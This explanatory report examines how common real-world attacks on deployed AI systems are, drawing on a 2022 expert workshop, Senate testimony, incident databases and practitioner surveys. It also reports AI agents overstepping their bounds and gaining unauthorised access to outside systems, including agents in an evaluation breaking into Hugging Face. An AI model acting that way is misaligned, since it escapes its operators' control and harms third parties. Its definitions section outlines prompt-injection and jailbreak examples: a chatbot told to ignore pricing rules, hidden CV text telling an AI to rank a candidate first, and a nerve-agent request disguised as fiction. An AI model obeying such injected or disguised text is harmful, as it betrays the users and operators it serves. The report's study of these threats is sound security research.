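# How Common Are Real-World Attacks on Deployed AI Systems, and How Do Industry and Government Judge the Threat?

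## What counts as a real-world attack on an AI system?

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, leak information, fail, or serve someone who is not entitled to it. Such attempts began long before chatbots. Spammers, for example, have been trying for decades to get past algorithmic mail filters (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*). Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them, have catalogued many ways to fool, corrupt and copy AI. That catalogue does not show how often anyone uses these methods "in the wild", meaning against a system in real use and not as a researcher or an authorised tester. Any estimate of that frequency depends a good deal on what counts as an attack.

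### The model, the system and the ways to attack them

An AI model is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers using examples. An AI system is the whole product or service built around one or more models, including ordinary software, data, sensors and any tools the model can operate.

The difference matters because an attacker can fool the model without making the whole system fail. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera model misreads a doctored stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic, because a rule forbids it to cross a blind junction at speed, or because the driver, if there is one, brakes. A published attack tested only on the model doesn't show how the rest of the car would have responded.

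*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) defines evasion and poisoning by treating the model as a function f(x, ω), where x is the input and ω is the parameters. Training picks ω so that f(x, ω) is close to the right answer y across a large set of examples. In evasion, the attacker leaves ω alone and changes x, the input to the trained model. In poisoning, the attacker changes the x or y of the training examples so that training produces a bad ω.

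Lohn's example of evasion uses a photograph of Healy Hall, a landmark of Georgetown University. A common image-recognition model classified it as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After Lohn made a series of changes that a person would struggle to notice, the model classified it as a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second, but it had the large advantage of using an exact copy of the target model. Without that copy, Lohn notes, the altered picture would still have a good chance of fooling other image classifiers, but it would be harder to make them classify it as a triceratops in particular.

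A criminal could use poisoning to get malware past an antivirus program that learns from the files it encounters. He would first release a harmless program that resembles the malware, so that the antivirus learns to treat such code as safe, and then release the malware itself. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that has no effect until a chosen signal appears. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a patch of white pixels that makes a poisoned image model return whatever label the attacker picked.

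Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. A firm might subscribe to a rival's translation service, feed it a few million sentences and train a model of its own on the results. No one has to break into anything. The copy has a second use, since an attacker can rehearse evasion on it in private. (Vassilev and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for attacks that recover details of the model's design or parameters.)

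Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Lohn imagines a company whose model offers medical diagnoses. Such models tend to make more confident predictions about cases they were trained on, so if the model's diagnosis is unusually confident for John Doe and less so for Jane Doe, who has similar symptoms, John's record was probably in the data. The attack would work even if the company had deleted every patient file after training.

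Prompt injection and jailbreaks are attacks on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to applications that combine untrusted text with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer, and give both to the model. The model cannot reliably tell which part it should obey. Injection is direct when the attacker types the text, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its pricing rules and grant a discount. It is indirect when the text is in something the model reads on another person's behalf. For example, a job applicant might hide white-on-white text in a CV telling any AI that reads it to rank the candidate first, and the recruiter who asked for the ranking would see nothing odd.

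In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the target is the provider's rules about what the model may produce. For example, a user might get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent by presenting the request as a scene from a novel. Jailbreaking and direct injection overlap, and people use the terms loosely. Jailbreaking differs much more from indirect injection, where the user is usually the victim.

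### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI that attacks

News reports put three different things under the heading of AI and hacking, and only attacks on AI systems are the subject here.

Attacks that use AI as a tool have some other target. In November 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, in which a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to do most of the work of attempted break-ins at about thirty organisations. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added an "AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure" to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and by that description it is another such case. The number of attackers using AI is a serious matter, but it does not measure how often AI systems are themselves attacked.

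AI agents, which are language-model systems that take actions with tools such as a browser or a command line, can also break into other systems on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on agents from recent OpenAI and Anthropic cases in which agents overstepped their intended bounds and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It also draws a useful distinction between safety, which protects the world from the AI system, and security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. Attacks on AI systems are a matter of security, so a chatbot giving bad medical advice when nobody is trying to trick it does not count as one.

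One event can fall into two of these classes. If hackers jailbreak a model by persuading it to drop its refusals, then use its help in a break-in, the jailbreak is an attack on an AI system but the break-in is not. A tally that counts the event in only one class will undercount the other.

### Two hard cases

Even within the category of attacks on AI systems, the boundary is unclear in two places, and where one draws it can greatly change the totals.

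Sources differ on whether ordinary hacking of software that runs AI counts as an attack on an AI system. An intruder who guesses the password to a hospital server and swaps the labels on its training scans has poisoned a model. If he instead encrypts the disk for ransom, the scan-reading system also stops working, but the same attack would work on payroll software. Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed practitioners, separate attacks specific to machine learning from everyday security threats such as weak access control, botnets and the theft of computing resources. Liaghati (2025), in *MITRE ATLAS*, uses a broader category. Her examples of recent malicious attacks include some on the computing workloads that host AI systems, which are "not part of the actual model".

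It is defensible either to count ordinary break-ins as attacks on AI systems or to leave them out. A company whose customer records leak through its chatbot's badly secured database will not much care that the model worked correctly. A reasonable rule is to count a break-in when it damages, exposes or gives away something that belongs to the AI system itself (the model, its data, its answers or paid access to it), and to leave out cases where the AI was incidental, such as a thief using a server's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Break-ins should still be counted separately from evasion and poisoning, because a combined total would suggest that criminals were using techniques from the research literature when they may only have exploited ordinary security flaws, such as an open port.

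It is also unclear where to draw the line with user behaviour that may not be an attack at all. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a face-recognition system to recognise the wearer. Most people wear them to block the sun. A football fan with a stadium ban might wear them to get past the camera at the gate, which looks like evasion. A woman walking past a police camera on her way to a protest might also wear them to avoid being recognised, but many people would hesitate to call her an attacker. All three cases would look the same in the system's records, so someone counting attacks from those records alone would have to guess at motives. The ambiguity shrinks as the behaviour takes more effort. For example, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for printing on one's spectacle frames a pattern that an algorithm designed to defeat face recognition.

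The law does not settle what counts as an attack on an AI system. Many provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, depend on "unauthorized access", which Musser and colleagues observe that many attacks on AI may not require. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, for example, often has a valid account and only types prompts. But the statute also forbids damaging a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage broadly enough to include any impairment of a system's integrity, so some of these attacks may still be crimes. Musser and colleagues expected other laws to cover most malicious cases and preferred to leave the question to the courts.

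### A ladder of evidence

Claims about attacks on AI rest on evidence of very unequal strength. It helps to sort them onto a ladder of five rungs. Take an email assistant, a language model that reads and answers a person's mail, and an attacker who plants instructions in a message:

1. Laboratory demonstration. Researchers build an assistant of their own and show that a planted instruction makes it forward a password. Lohn's triceratops belongs on this rung too.
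2. Flaw shown in a live product. Researchers get the trick to work on an assistant that people really use, and tell the maker. The flaw may then receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, as EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, did.
3. Attempt seen in the wild. Someone who is not a researcher sends such messages to real people, and a security company spots them.
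4. Confirmed compromise. An assistant in real use obeyed, and the password went out.
5. Measured harm. Someone has established what the compromise cost, in money or injuries or secrets. MITRE (2023) put the losses from one attack, on a face-recognition system that a foreign tax authority used, at over $77 million.

Security agencies drew similar lines for ordinary software years ago. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Under the criteria in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw is listed only if there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. A CVE entry, scanning for the flaw, research on it, and working proof-of-concept code are not enough. Attempts do qualify, but CISA defines them separately from successes, and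 it counts even a successful attack on a honeypot (a decoy meant to draw attackers in) as an attempt, because the attacker gained nothing real. These distinctions apply well to AI, but the term "malicious code" fits less well, since a prompt injection can be written in ordinary English.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, has a coarser scale specifically for AI. It maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and its *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter ATLAS by grade, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents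 as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones. The grades apply to techniques rather than individual events. One use by one attacker is enough for "realized", so a method that criminals tried once in 2021 can get the same grade as one they use every day.

If nobody has confirmed a particular kind of compromise, it may be that none has happened, or that nobody was in a position to notice. An assistant that forwards a password by email leaves the sent message as evidence, but copying a model by collecting its answers over time looks to the provider like heavy use by a customer.

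### Three meanings of "common"

Even with perfect evidence, people could disagree about whether attacks are common, because "common" can mean that there are many attacks in total, that a large share of organisations have suffered one, or that the rate per system or per use is high.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A thousand companies each run one chatbot, and each chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a year, for a total of 10 million. Attackers succeed 100 times that year, at 20 of the companies.

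| Meaning of "common" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many events in total | 100 in a year | about two a week |
| Large share of organisations | 20 of 1,000 | 2 percent |
| High rate per system | 100 over 1,000 chatbots | one per chatbot every ten years |
| High rate per use | 100 in 10 million | one in 100,000 conversations |

Attacks can be numerous in total but rare relative to how much a system is used. A security journalist would then have a new story every few days and could fairly call attacks common, while a customer opening a chat window could fairly ignore the risk. Conversely, if attackers compromise four of a new product's 40 users, the total is trivial but the rate is alarming.

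The kind of evidence tends to determine whether one gets a share, a total or a rate. Surveys give the share of organisations reporting attacks. Incident databases and security companies' telemetry (the data they collect automatically from the systems they watch) mostly give totals. Calculating a rate also requires the number of conversations or deployed systems, which often only the provider knows. Even a total depends on the unit counted. If 5,000 agents read one web page with a planted instruction, that could count as one attack or 5,000 attempts.

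The total number of successful attacks and the rate per conversation can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the thousand companies hold ten times as many conversations the following year, and successful attacks triple to 300. The total has risen, but the rate has fallen from ten per million conversations to three. Forecasters in this field seldom specify which measure they mean. Lohn wrote in 2020 that the attacks in his primer were "likely to become common", and the experts at the July 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on expected attacks to become more frequent as AI spread into more uses. In the hypothetical second year, both forecasts could be correct about the total even though each conversation had become safer.

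## What did industry and government experts conclude at the 2022 workshop?

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a technology-policy programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center brought experts together to discuss how flaws in AI systems compare with flaws in ordinary software. Musser and colleagues published the conclusions in April 2023. The experts thought that attacks on AI had so far happened mostly in research, that there was some evidence of real attackers, and that attacks would become more frequent as AI spread. They made this forecast four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when chatbots were not yet in wide use.

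### Who took part and what "consensus" meant

The report has 17 authors, five of whom organised the workshop, and the acknowledgements name three more participants. The group included people from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and MITRE, the head of machine-learning ethics at Twitter, and several lawyers. The organisers say that government officials with significant responsibility for overseeing AI also attended, but only two of the 17 author biographies name a government employer, and a few name no employer at all. Jonathan Elliott was head of testing at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Jonathan Spring worked at Carnegie Mellon University at the time of the workshop and had joined CISA by the time the report came out. The report is therefore better evidence of what AI security specialists and policy researchers thought than of what government officials thought.

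The group reached its views by discussion, and Musser and colleagues say their text summarizes the workshop's "general consensus". CSET says a majority of participants supported the recommendations, but individual authors held a wide range of views and did not necessarily endorse every one. Musser and colleagues give no vote counts, questionnaire results or probabilities, so readers can't tell how many participants supported a given point or how confident they were.

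Participants "agreed" that the risk of attacks would probably grow, but they only "suspected" where attacks would be most common. They disagreed on some questions, including whether to disclose AI flaws that nobody can fix. One participant argued that secrecy is more valuable for these flaws because publicity would mainly help attackers. Another argued that because users have to live with the flaws, they should hear about them early enough to protect themselves.

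### The judgement of the threat

The experts shared an expectation that "deep learning-based attacks" would become more frequent. The phrase meant attacks on systems that use deep learning, rather than attacks carried out with it. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, is machine learning with many-layered neural networks.

Participants suspected that attacks would be most common where defeating a model gave private hackers a clear financial benefit or a state a strategic advantage. They did not claim that AI was the weakest part of most computer systems, since ordinary software already had many flaws that were easy to exploit. But they saw this as no reason to put off work on AI.

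The statement that there was "some evidence" of real hackers exploiting deep-learning systems had thin support. In an endnote, Musser and colleagues cite MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and the Senate testimony of a Google executive, Andrew Moore. They add that after the workshop, users of the newly released ChatGPT began working together on prompts to make it ignore its safety rules. That was a real attack by the definition used here, but it required none of the mathematics in the research literature.

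### Andrew Moore's testimony

Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, gave a much more urgent account two months before the workshop. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee, in its *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), that outsiders poisoning Google's own systems had sounded like science fiction five years earlier, "but it has happened to me". He said he had dealt with such attacks directly and that doing so was now a major part of defence.

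Moore's testimony is valuable because it is first-hand and he had access to information that outsiders did not. But it is very short, and he did not say which system the attackers had poisoned, when, how often, or whether the bad data changed what any model did. On the ladder of evidence, it is at least an attempt in the wild and may well be a confirmed compromise, but nobody could verify that from what he told the senators.

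Musser and colleagues also quote Moore as saying that defending AI systems from adversarial attacks was "absolutely the place where the battle's being fought". His meaning is less clear in the transcript. Just before that line, he described Google Cloud's work with a Pentagon unit on secure cloud management, and the need to prepare for attacks in which each side tries to think several moves ahead of the other. He may have meant attacks on AI, which he had raised a few sentences earlier, or cyber defence more broadly. His prepared text does not make clear which he meant. In *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore*, Moore (2022) described adversarial AI as "an increasing area of research" and did not mention any poisoning of Google's systems.

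The other two witnesses had access to different evidence. Lohn (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, told the senators that there were few openly reported attacks on AI algorithms outside a laboratory. He added that he had no access to classified sources or private company data, and that there were surely incidents he did not know about. He later helped organise the workshop. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee that his company's security team had seen an "uptick" in adversarial attacks on AI over the previous five years, but he gave no figures. He also quoted the National Security Commission on AI's 2021 conclusion that such attacks were already affecting commercial systems. He and Moore had both served on the commission, a federal advisory body.

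These accounts are compatible, since Google and Microsoft could have been dealing with attacks regularly while almost none became public. But both companies sold cloud security, and both witnesses used the hearing to recommend moving to the cloud, so their testimony alone is not enough to conclude that attacks were common.

### The public counts in September 2022

Musser and colleagues looked at three public records in September 2022 and put the results in their endnotes.

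| Public record | Relevant entries | Clear cases of a standard research attack used in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Case studies in MITRE's ATLAS | 15 | 1 (Tay) |
| AI Incident Database, incidents tagged as deliberate | 4 | 1 (poisoning of an image algorithm) |
| National Vulnerability Database, CVEs about a machine-learning model | 1 | 0 (a CVE records a flaw, not an attack) |

Of the 15 ATLAS cases, only Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse, resembled both a real attack and a type that researchers study. The clear case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, was malicious tampering with the images that an algorithm returned for "Jewish baby stroller". The other three deliberate incidents were poor matches. In the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", someone manipulated trading algorithms but may not have meant to cause a crash. Another incident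 concerned blockchain security rather than AI, and the last was a deepfake made to warn the public about deepfakes.

The one CVE described a weakness in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, that could let an attacker use model extraction to get spam past it. For comparison, Horvitz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a single popular program for building neural networks had 201 ordinary security flaws, such as memory errors. These counts don't show how common each kind of flaw is, because people designed the CVE system for bugs in code and have decades of practice at reporting them, while few people were looking for flaws in models or thought to record them as CVEs.

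The counts of actual attacks aren't strong evidence either. The AI Incident Database depends on public reports and mostly covers failures and misuse. ATLAS accepts cases from contributors, but companies are reluctant to draw attention to successful attacks, and Musser and colleagues thought it was probably a "severe undercount". None of the records include the number of AI systems in use, so they can't be used to calculate an attack rate.

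A count of one would also be a weak basis for an estimate even if the record were complete. If attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. Observing one attack is then compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 per period. If the record includes only a fraction p of attacks, we have to divide both ends of that range by p. At one in a hundred, the range becomes roughly 2.5 to 557, and nobody knew what p was. The September 2022 counts show that the public had very few documented cases to learn from, but they are compatible with anything from a handful of attacks to hundreds.

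### What would confirm or refute the forecast

The workshop's forecast that attacks would become more frequent included no date and no amount, so it is hard to prove wrong. If five years had passed without an increase, a participant could still have said that one was coming.

The forecast lacks details needed to test it. Researchers would have to define what counts as an attack, monitor the same kinds of system with the same effort each year, and record how widely organisations use them. The forecast would be right if use grew several times over and confirmed attacks also increased, but wrong if use grew that much and several years of equally careful monitoring found no more attacks than before. Longer lists of attacks in public databases would be weak evidence for the forecast, since lists also grow when more people report attacks.

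A lack of publicly reported attacks would also be weak evidence against the forecast. Musser and colleagues expected the problem to stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded, because many security teams lacked the skills to detect attacks on AI and organisations had little reason to disclose them. They may be right, but this means the forecast is consistent with both few reported attacks and many. Evidence against it would have to come from people who searched for attacks, for example in a company's own logs, and found few.

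The group's suspicion about motives is easier to test, because one can compare attacks on systems that protect money or strategic interests with attacks on systems that don't. Some early cases fit the suspicion. The attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system had an obvious financial motive. As an example of a strategic motive, Horvitz described how a group allegedly within the Chinese government added random characters to the ends of tweets so that Twitter's spam filter would not recognise repeated propaganda about the Uyghurs.

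Several of the best-documented cases fit the group's view less well. Tay's users and many of the people who shared early ChatGPT jailbreaks seem to have acted out of curiosity, mischief or malice, with no obvious interest in money or strategic advantage. These cases are only mild evidence against the group's view, because pranksters want an audience, which makes pranks more likely than fraud to become known. But anyone who looked for attacks only where there was money to steal would have missed some of the earliest ones.

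In his written testimony, Lohn made a narrower prediction that would be easier to check. He expected adversaries to attack military AI as soon as it proved its value on the battlefield. He still gave no date, but he specified the target and what would trigger the attacks.

### Why AI flaws are different

Musser and colleagues described four ways flaws in AI systems tend to differ from flaws in ordinary software. These differences matter for the forecast because how easily a company can find and repair a flaw affects how long attackers can use it.

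A weakness in an AI model comes from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, whereas an ordinary software bug is often a mistake in code that a programmer can point to. Developers may therefore be unable to predict a model's weaknesses before training it, and testing every possible input afterwards is impractical.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A software company can usually write a patch, but fixing a model may require retraining it, which can be expensive and may make it worse at its normal work. There is rarely any guarantee that retraining won't introduce new flaws, and some flaws may have no feasible fix. Repair can be simpler when the problem lies in how the model fits into a larger product, since filtering the inputs may be enough.

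Flaws in AI can be short-lived or limited to some copies of a model. If a company retrains its fraud detector every night on the day's transactions, a trick that works on Tuesday may fail on Wednesday, even if nobody noticed it. Or if a company puts a model on customers' phones and each copy adapts to its owner, an attack that works on one phone may not work on another. Defences can also stop working after retraining or work on only some copies.

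Finally, it is often unclear what counts as a flaw, partly because attacks can be hard to tell from innocent behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses, and partly because ownership can be divided. The CVE process generally lets a product's owner decide what counts as a vulnerability in it. But one company may own a base model, another the adapted version, and a third the patent on the training algorithm, so it may not be obvious who decides.

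Some of these differences help attackers, and others hinder them. If companies can't repair a flaw, they are more likely to keep the system running and try to limit the damage, which leaves the flaw open to attack. Administrators of ordinary software also sometimes leave known flaws in place when patching is difficult or slow. However, a model that keeps changing is harder to attack repeatedly, and an attack that works on only one version is less useful to a criminal who wants many victims.

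### Why the group advised against separate processes and new hacking laws

Despite these differences, participants judged that existing security arrangements were probably broad enough for many AI flaws, and they did not think AI needed a separate system. Those arrangements include a standard method of scoring a flaw's severity, the CVE catalogue, and coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately and allows time for a fix. Musser and colleagues also saw attacks on deep learning as, in some ways, more elaborate versions of attacks on older kinds of machine learning.

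They attached conditions to this advice. The report warned companies against asking a security team to assess models without more training and resources, since years of protecting servers don't automatically teach a team how to do it. It also recommended building security into AI products from the start. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes "two lines of code", while adding defences can take hundreds. Several others thought that AI flaws were more like algorithmic bias than software bugs, since in both cases poor data and design choices can cause harm without a single faulty line of code. They wanted security specialists to learn from people who study bias.

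The group wanted, in large part, better evidence about attacks. CSET's *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* described "a serious need for greater information sharing". Several participants from industry and government said that regular exchanges would help them, but that no network for this existed. The report proposed options ranging from informal meetings to a formal organisation where companies could describe attacks in confidence. It also recommended that government provide test beds and audit tools, and that AI researchers work with security practitioners on more realistic attacks. Some studies, for example, assumed that an attacker could alter individual pixels in the image a model received, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do.

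The recommendation was that there was "no need at this time" to amend hacking law. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *Van Buren v. United States*, had made it clearer that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which focuses on unauthorised access, fits some attacks on AI badly. The court held that a person allowed to use a computer system does not commit "unauthorized access" merely by using its information in a way that the terms of service forbid.

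Musser and colleagues still thought that a new crime of "AI hacking" would do more harm than good. Critics had complained for years that the existing statute was too broad and put honest security researchers at legal risk, and a new offence would probably raise the same problem. A law that forbids only attacks on models would also be difficult to write if it is unclear what counts as an attack.

Prosecutors could also use other laws. If someone put tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misread it and hurt a bystander, prosecutors might struggle to call that computer hacking, but they could charge the person with a crime such as endangerment. Wire fraud could cover many attacks that cost the victim money. The group asked agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to explain how their existing powers applied to insecure AI. The commission already brought cases against companies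 that failed to protect customer data.

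## What do practitioners say has happened to their own AI systems, and how worried are they?

The experts at the 2022 workshop had very few public cases to draw on. People who build and run AI systems may know of attacks that were never made public. Since about 2020, researchers have interviewed or surveyed a few hundred of these practitioners. Few described an attack on the machine learning itself. More described ordinary hacking, and many thought nobody would bother to attack their models.

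### The early interviews

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and six colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and none were start-ups. Ten were in cybersecurity and four were in government.

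The interviewers asked each organisation which attack would affect it most, so the answers reflect fear rather than experience. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model through its answers) and only two chose evasion by altered inputs. The published counts for all attacks add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because people remembered Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A financial company that used machine learning to recommend products told them it worried about a similar attack.

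Most of these organisations would have struggled to notice an attack. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, and the other three were government bodies. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

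For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at 11 European start-ups, all with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had earlier declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Participants drew a diagram of their own system and marked where someone might attack it. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says that they were held online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year is probably a mistake.

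One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen real attacks first-hand and described common criminals carrying out semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or in the processes around it. The criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, and the participant had not yet seen a "systematic scientific" approach to this kind of crime. The account mentions "plenty of cases" but does not give their number, targets or losses.

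In the other interviews, participants more often doubted the threat than reported experiencing it. Seven of the 15 participants questioned whether attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who ran a service where the public could upload images, said people might try to get around something that way. But the company had "not observed that much yet", so poisoning was not really a concern. The company may still have seen some attempts, and a yes-or-no survey question could have recorded this answer either way.

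Participants also mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary hacking. One participant's discussion of evasion turned to who held the cryptographic keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious Python code, although the interviewers meant a backdoor created by poisoned training data. This confusion makes it risky to take a "yes" in any later survey at face value.

### What 139 practitioners reported in 2022

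The best survey of actual experience is by Grosse and colleagues (2022), because they asked people to describe what had happened. In an anonymous online form, they asked 139 practitioners: "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Twenty-four people, or 17.3 percent, said yes. The question did not specify a time period or define "circumvention", but in a follow-up question the researchers asked for a short account of the most severe case.

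Only five of the 24 (3.6 percent of the whole sample) described an attack specific to machine learning. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed, without being sure, had nothing to do with machine learning. Four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave no description or one too vague to classify, such as "brute force attacks".

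Three of those five cases concerned evasion. In one, users of a recruitment system spammed it to improve their chances in a job search. The other two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous routes, though the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two cases concerned poisoning. One was a vague remark about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, a partner company's workers who labeled the training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

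So a reader who wants the share of practitioners with experience of an attack can get quite different answers from the same 24 people.

| What counts | People out of 139 | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any circumvention | 24 | 17.3% | 12% to 24% |
| Specific to machine learning, or too vague to tell | 14 | 10.1% | 6% to 16% |
| Specific to machine learning | 5 | 3.6% | 1.5% to 8% |
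| Specific to machine learning, without the two doubtful cases | 3 | 2.2% | 0.7% to 6% |

The intervals show how much chance could have moved each figure. For the third row, if the true share among all practitioners is p, the observed share in random samples of 139 has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/139). The interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 5/139. It runs from about 1.5 to 8.1 percent, so chance alone leaves the true figure uncertain by a factor of about five.

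That calculation assumes a random sample, but Grosse and colleagues did not draw one. They started with the personal contacts of the two lead authors, then approached members of online communities, including one built around a toolkit for testing models against attacks. Nearly 29 percent of the participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning. Such people may be more likely to work where attacks happen, and are surely more likely to recognise one. Another nine people declined after seeing the form because they felt they knew too little, had never been exposed to the subject or found it irrelevant, and most of them would presumably have answered no.

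Other features of the sample push the figure down. Some 35 participants were academics without industry experience, so they may not have had a deployed system. If none of them reported an attack, leaving them out raises the share from 3.6 to 4.8 percent. One person refused to take part over confidentiality. Participants could also report only the attacks they had noticed, as with every source of this kind.

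Respondents were asked to describe only their most severe case, which left most circumventions undescribed. Seven people had experienced one circumvention, six had experienced two, one had experienced three, two had experienced four, and eight had experienced more than four. That makes at least 70 circumventions, at least 40 of them experienced by the last eight people, and the researchers have descriptions of at most 24. If one of those eight described a data breach as the worst case, any evasion or poisoning that person also experienced would not appear in the count of five.

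At least one plausible attack appeared elsewhere in the form. When asked about a different threat, a participant mentioned users who tested comments to learn what triggered the spam and abuse filters their company had in real use, then shared their findings so that others could evade the filters. Another participant had seen poisoning and evasion, but during an authorized penetration test. A third described something like poisoning that was caused by a badly configured filter, not an attacker.

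The survey suggests that a few percent of people working with machine learning in about 2022 knew of an attack on a machine learning system, and the true figure might be two or three times higher. It cannot show what share of companies were attacked, because an employee may not hear about an attack on a colleague's system, and two colleagues may report the same attack. It also predates ChatGPT, so it barely covers prompt injection.

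### How worried were they?

Grosse and colleagues also asked participants to rate their risk of falling victim to an attack on their AI within the next 12 months. About 17.2 percent rated it high or very high, while 49.6 percent rated it low or very low. The scale ran from 1 to 5 with no probabilities attached, so one participant could call a one-in-twenty chance high and another could call it very low, and the answers can't be checked against later events.

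Before naming any attack, the researchers asked participants an open question about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI, and nearly everyone answered. They sorted the answers by topic, and one answer could fall under several. Worries about data came up 52 times, often in terms as general as "data security", and ordinary security problems such as user access came up 35 times. Attacks on machine learning came up 21 times, including seven mentions of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model stealing. One participant said that traditional attacks also work on AI and still seemed the most common.

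Participants gave higher ratings when the form described an attack and asked whether it was relevant to them. Poisoning was rated highest, as in the interviews by Kumar and colleagues. But the form described poisoning first, and the researchers, who could not shuffle the order, thought participants might have tired by the later attacks.

The study included a made-up threat as a check, in which poisoned training data would delete a model before anyone had trained it. On average, participants rated it far below the real attacks, which suggests that most of them were reading the descriptions. Some still reported high concern about it, so prompted ratings include some worry about anything that sounds dangerous.

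Participants who knew about adversarial machine learning were significantly more worried about each of the real attacks, although they had not experienced significantly more circumventions. Staff at IT security companies also rated several attacks as more relevant than other participants did. Training may help people see a danger that their colleagues miss, but it may also make a remote danger easier to imagine. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these effects.

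People who had seen more circumventions reported more protective measures, such as security testing or a plan for responding to incidents. So did those who expected an attack and those whose organisations had used machine learning for longer. The survey does not show whether the circumventions or the protective measures came first, since a company that monitors its systems closely will also detect more attempts.

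### Incidents and vulnerabilities in the later studies

Later research adds cases and context, but no better estimate of how many practitioners have suffered an attack. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones in a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because someone had not followed established good practice in security or privacy. This fits the 2022 survey, where data breaches and ordinary hacking outnumbered evasion and poisoning. Like the public databases, the 2024 database can't be used to calculate how often attacks occur.

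Practitioners also lack an agreed way to describe what happened to them. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reports of AI security incidents need a separate classification, because existing schemes deal either with ordinary security or with AI safety in general. They regard it as established that a growing number of threats exploit AI systems in practice. With a common vocabulary, the nine people who gave unusable answers in the 2022 survey could have ticked boxes for the target, the method and the evidence of intent, and the range of 3.6 to 10.1 percent would have been narrower.

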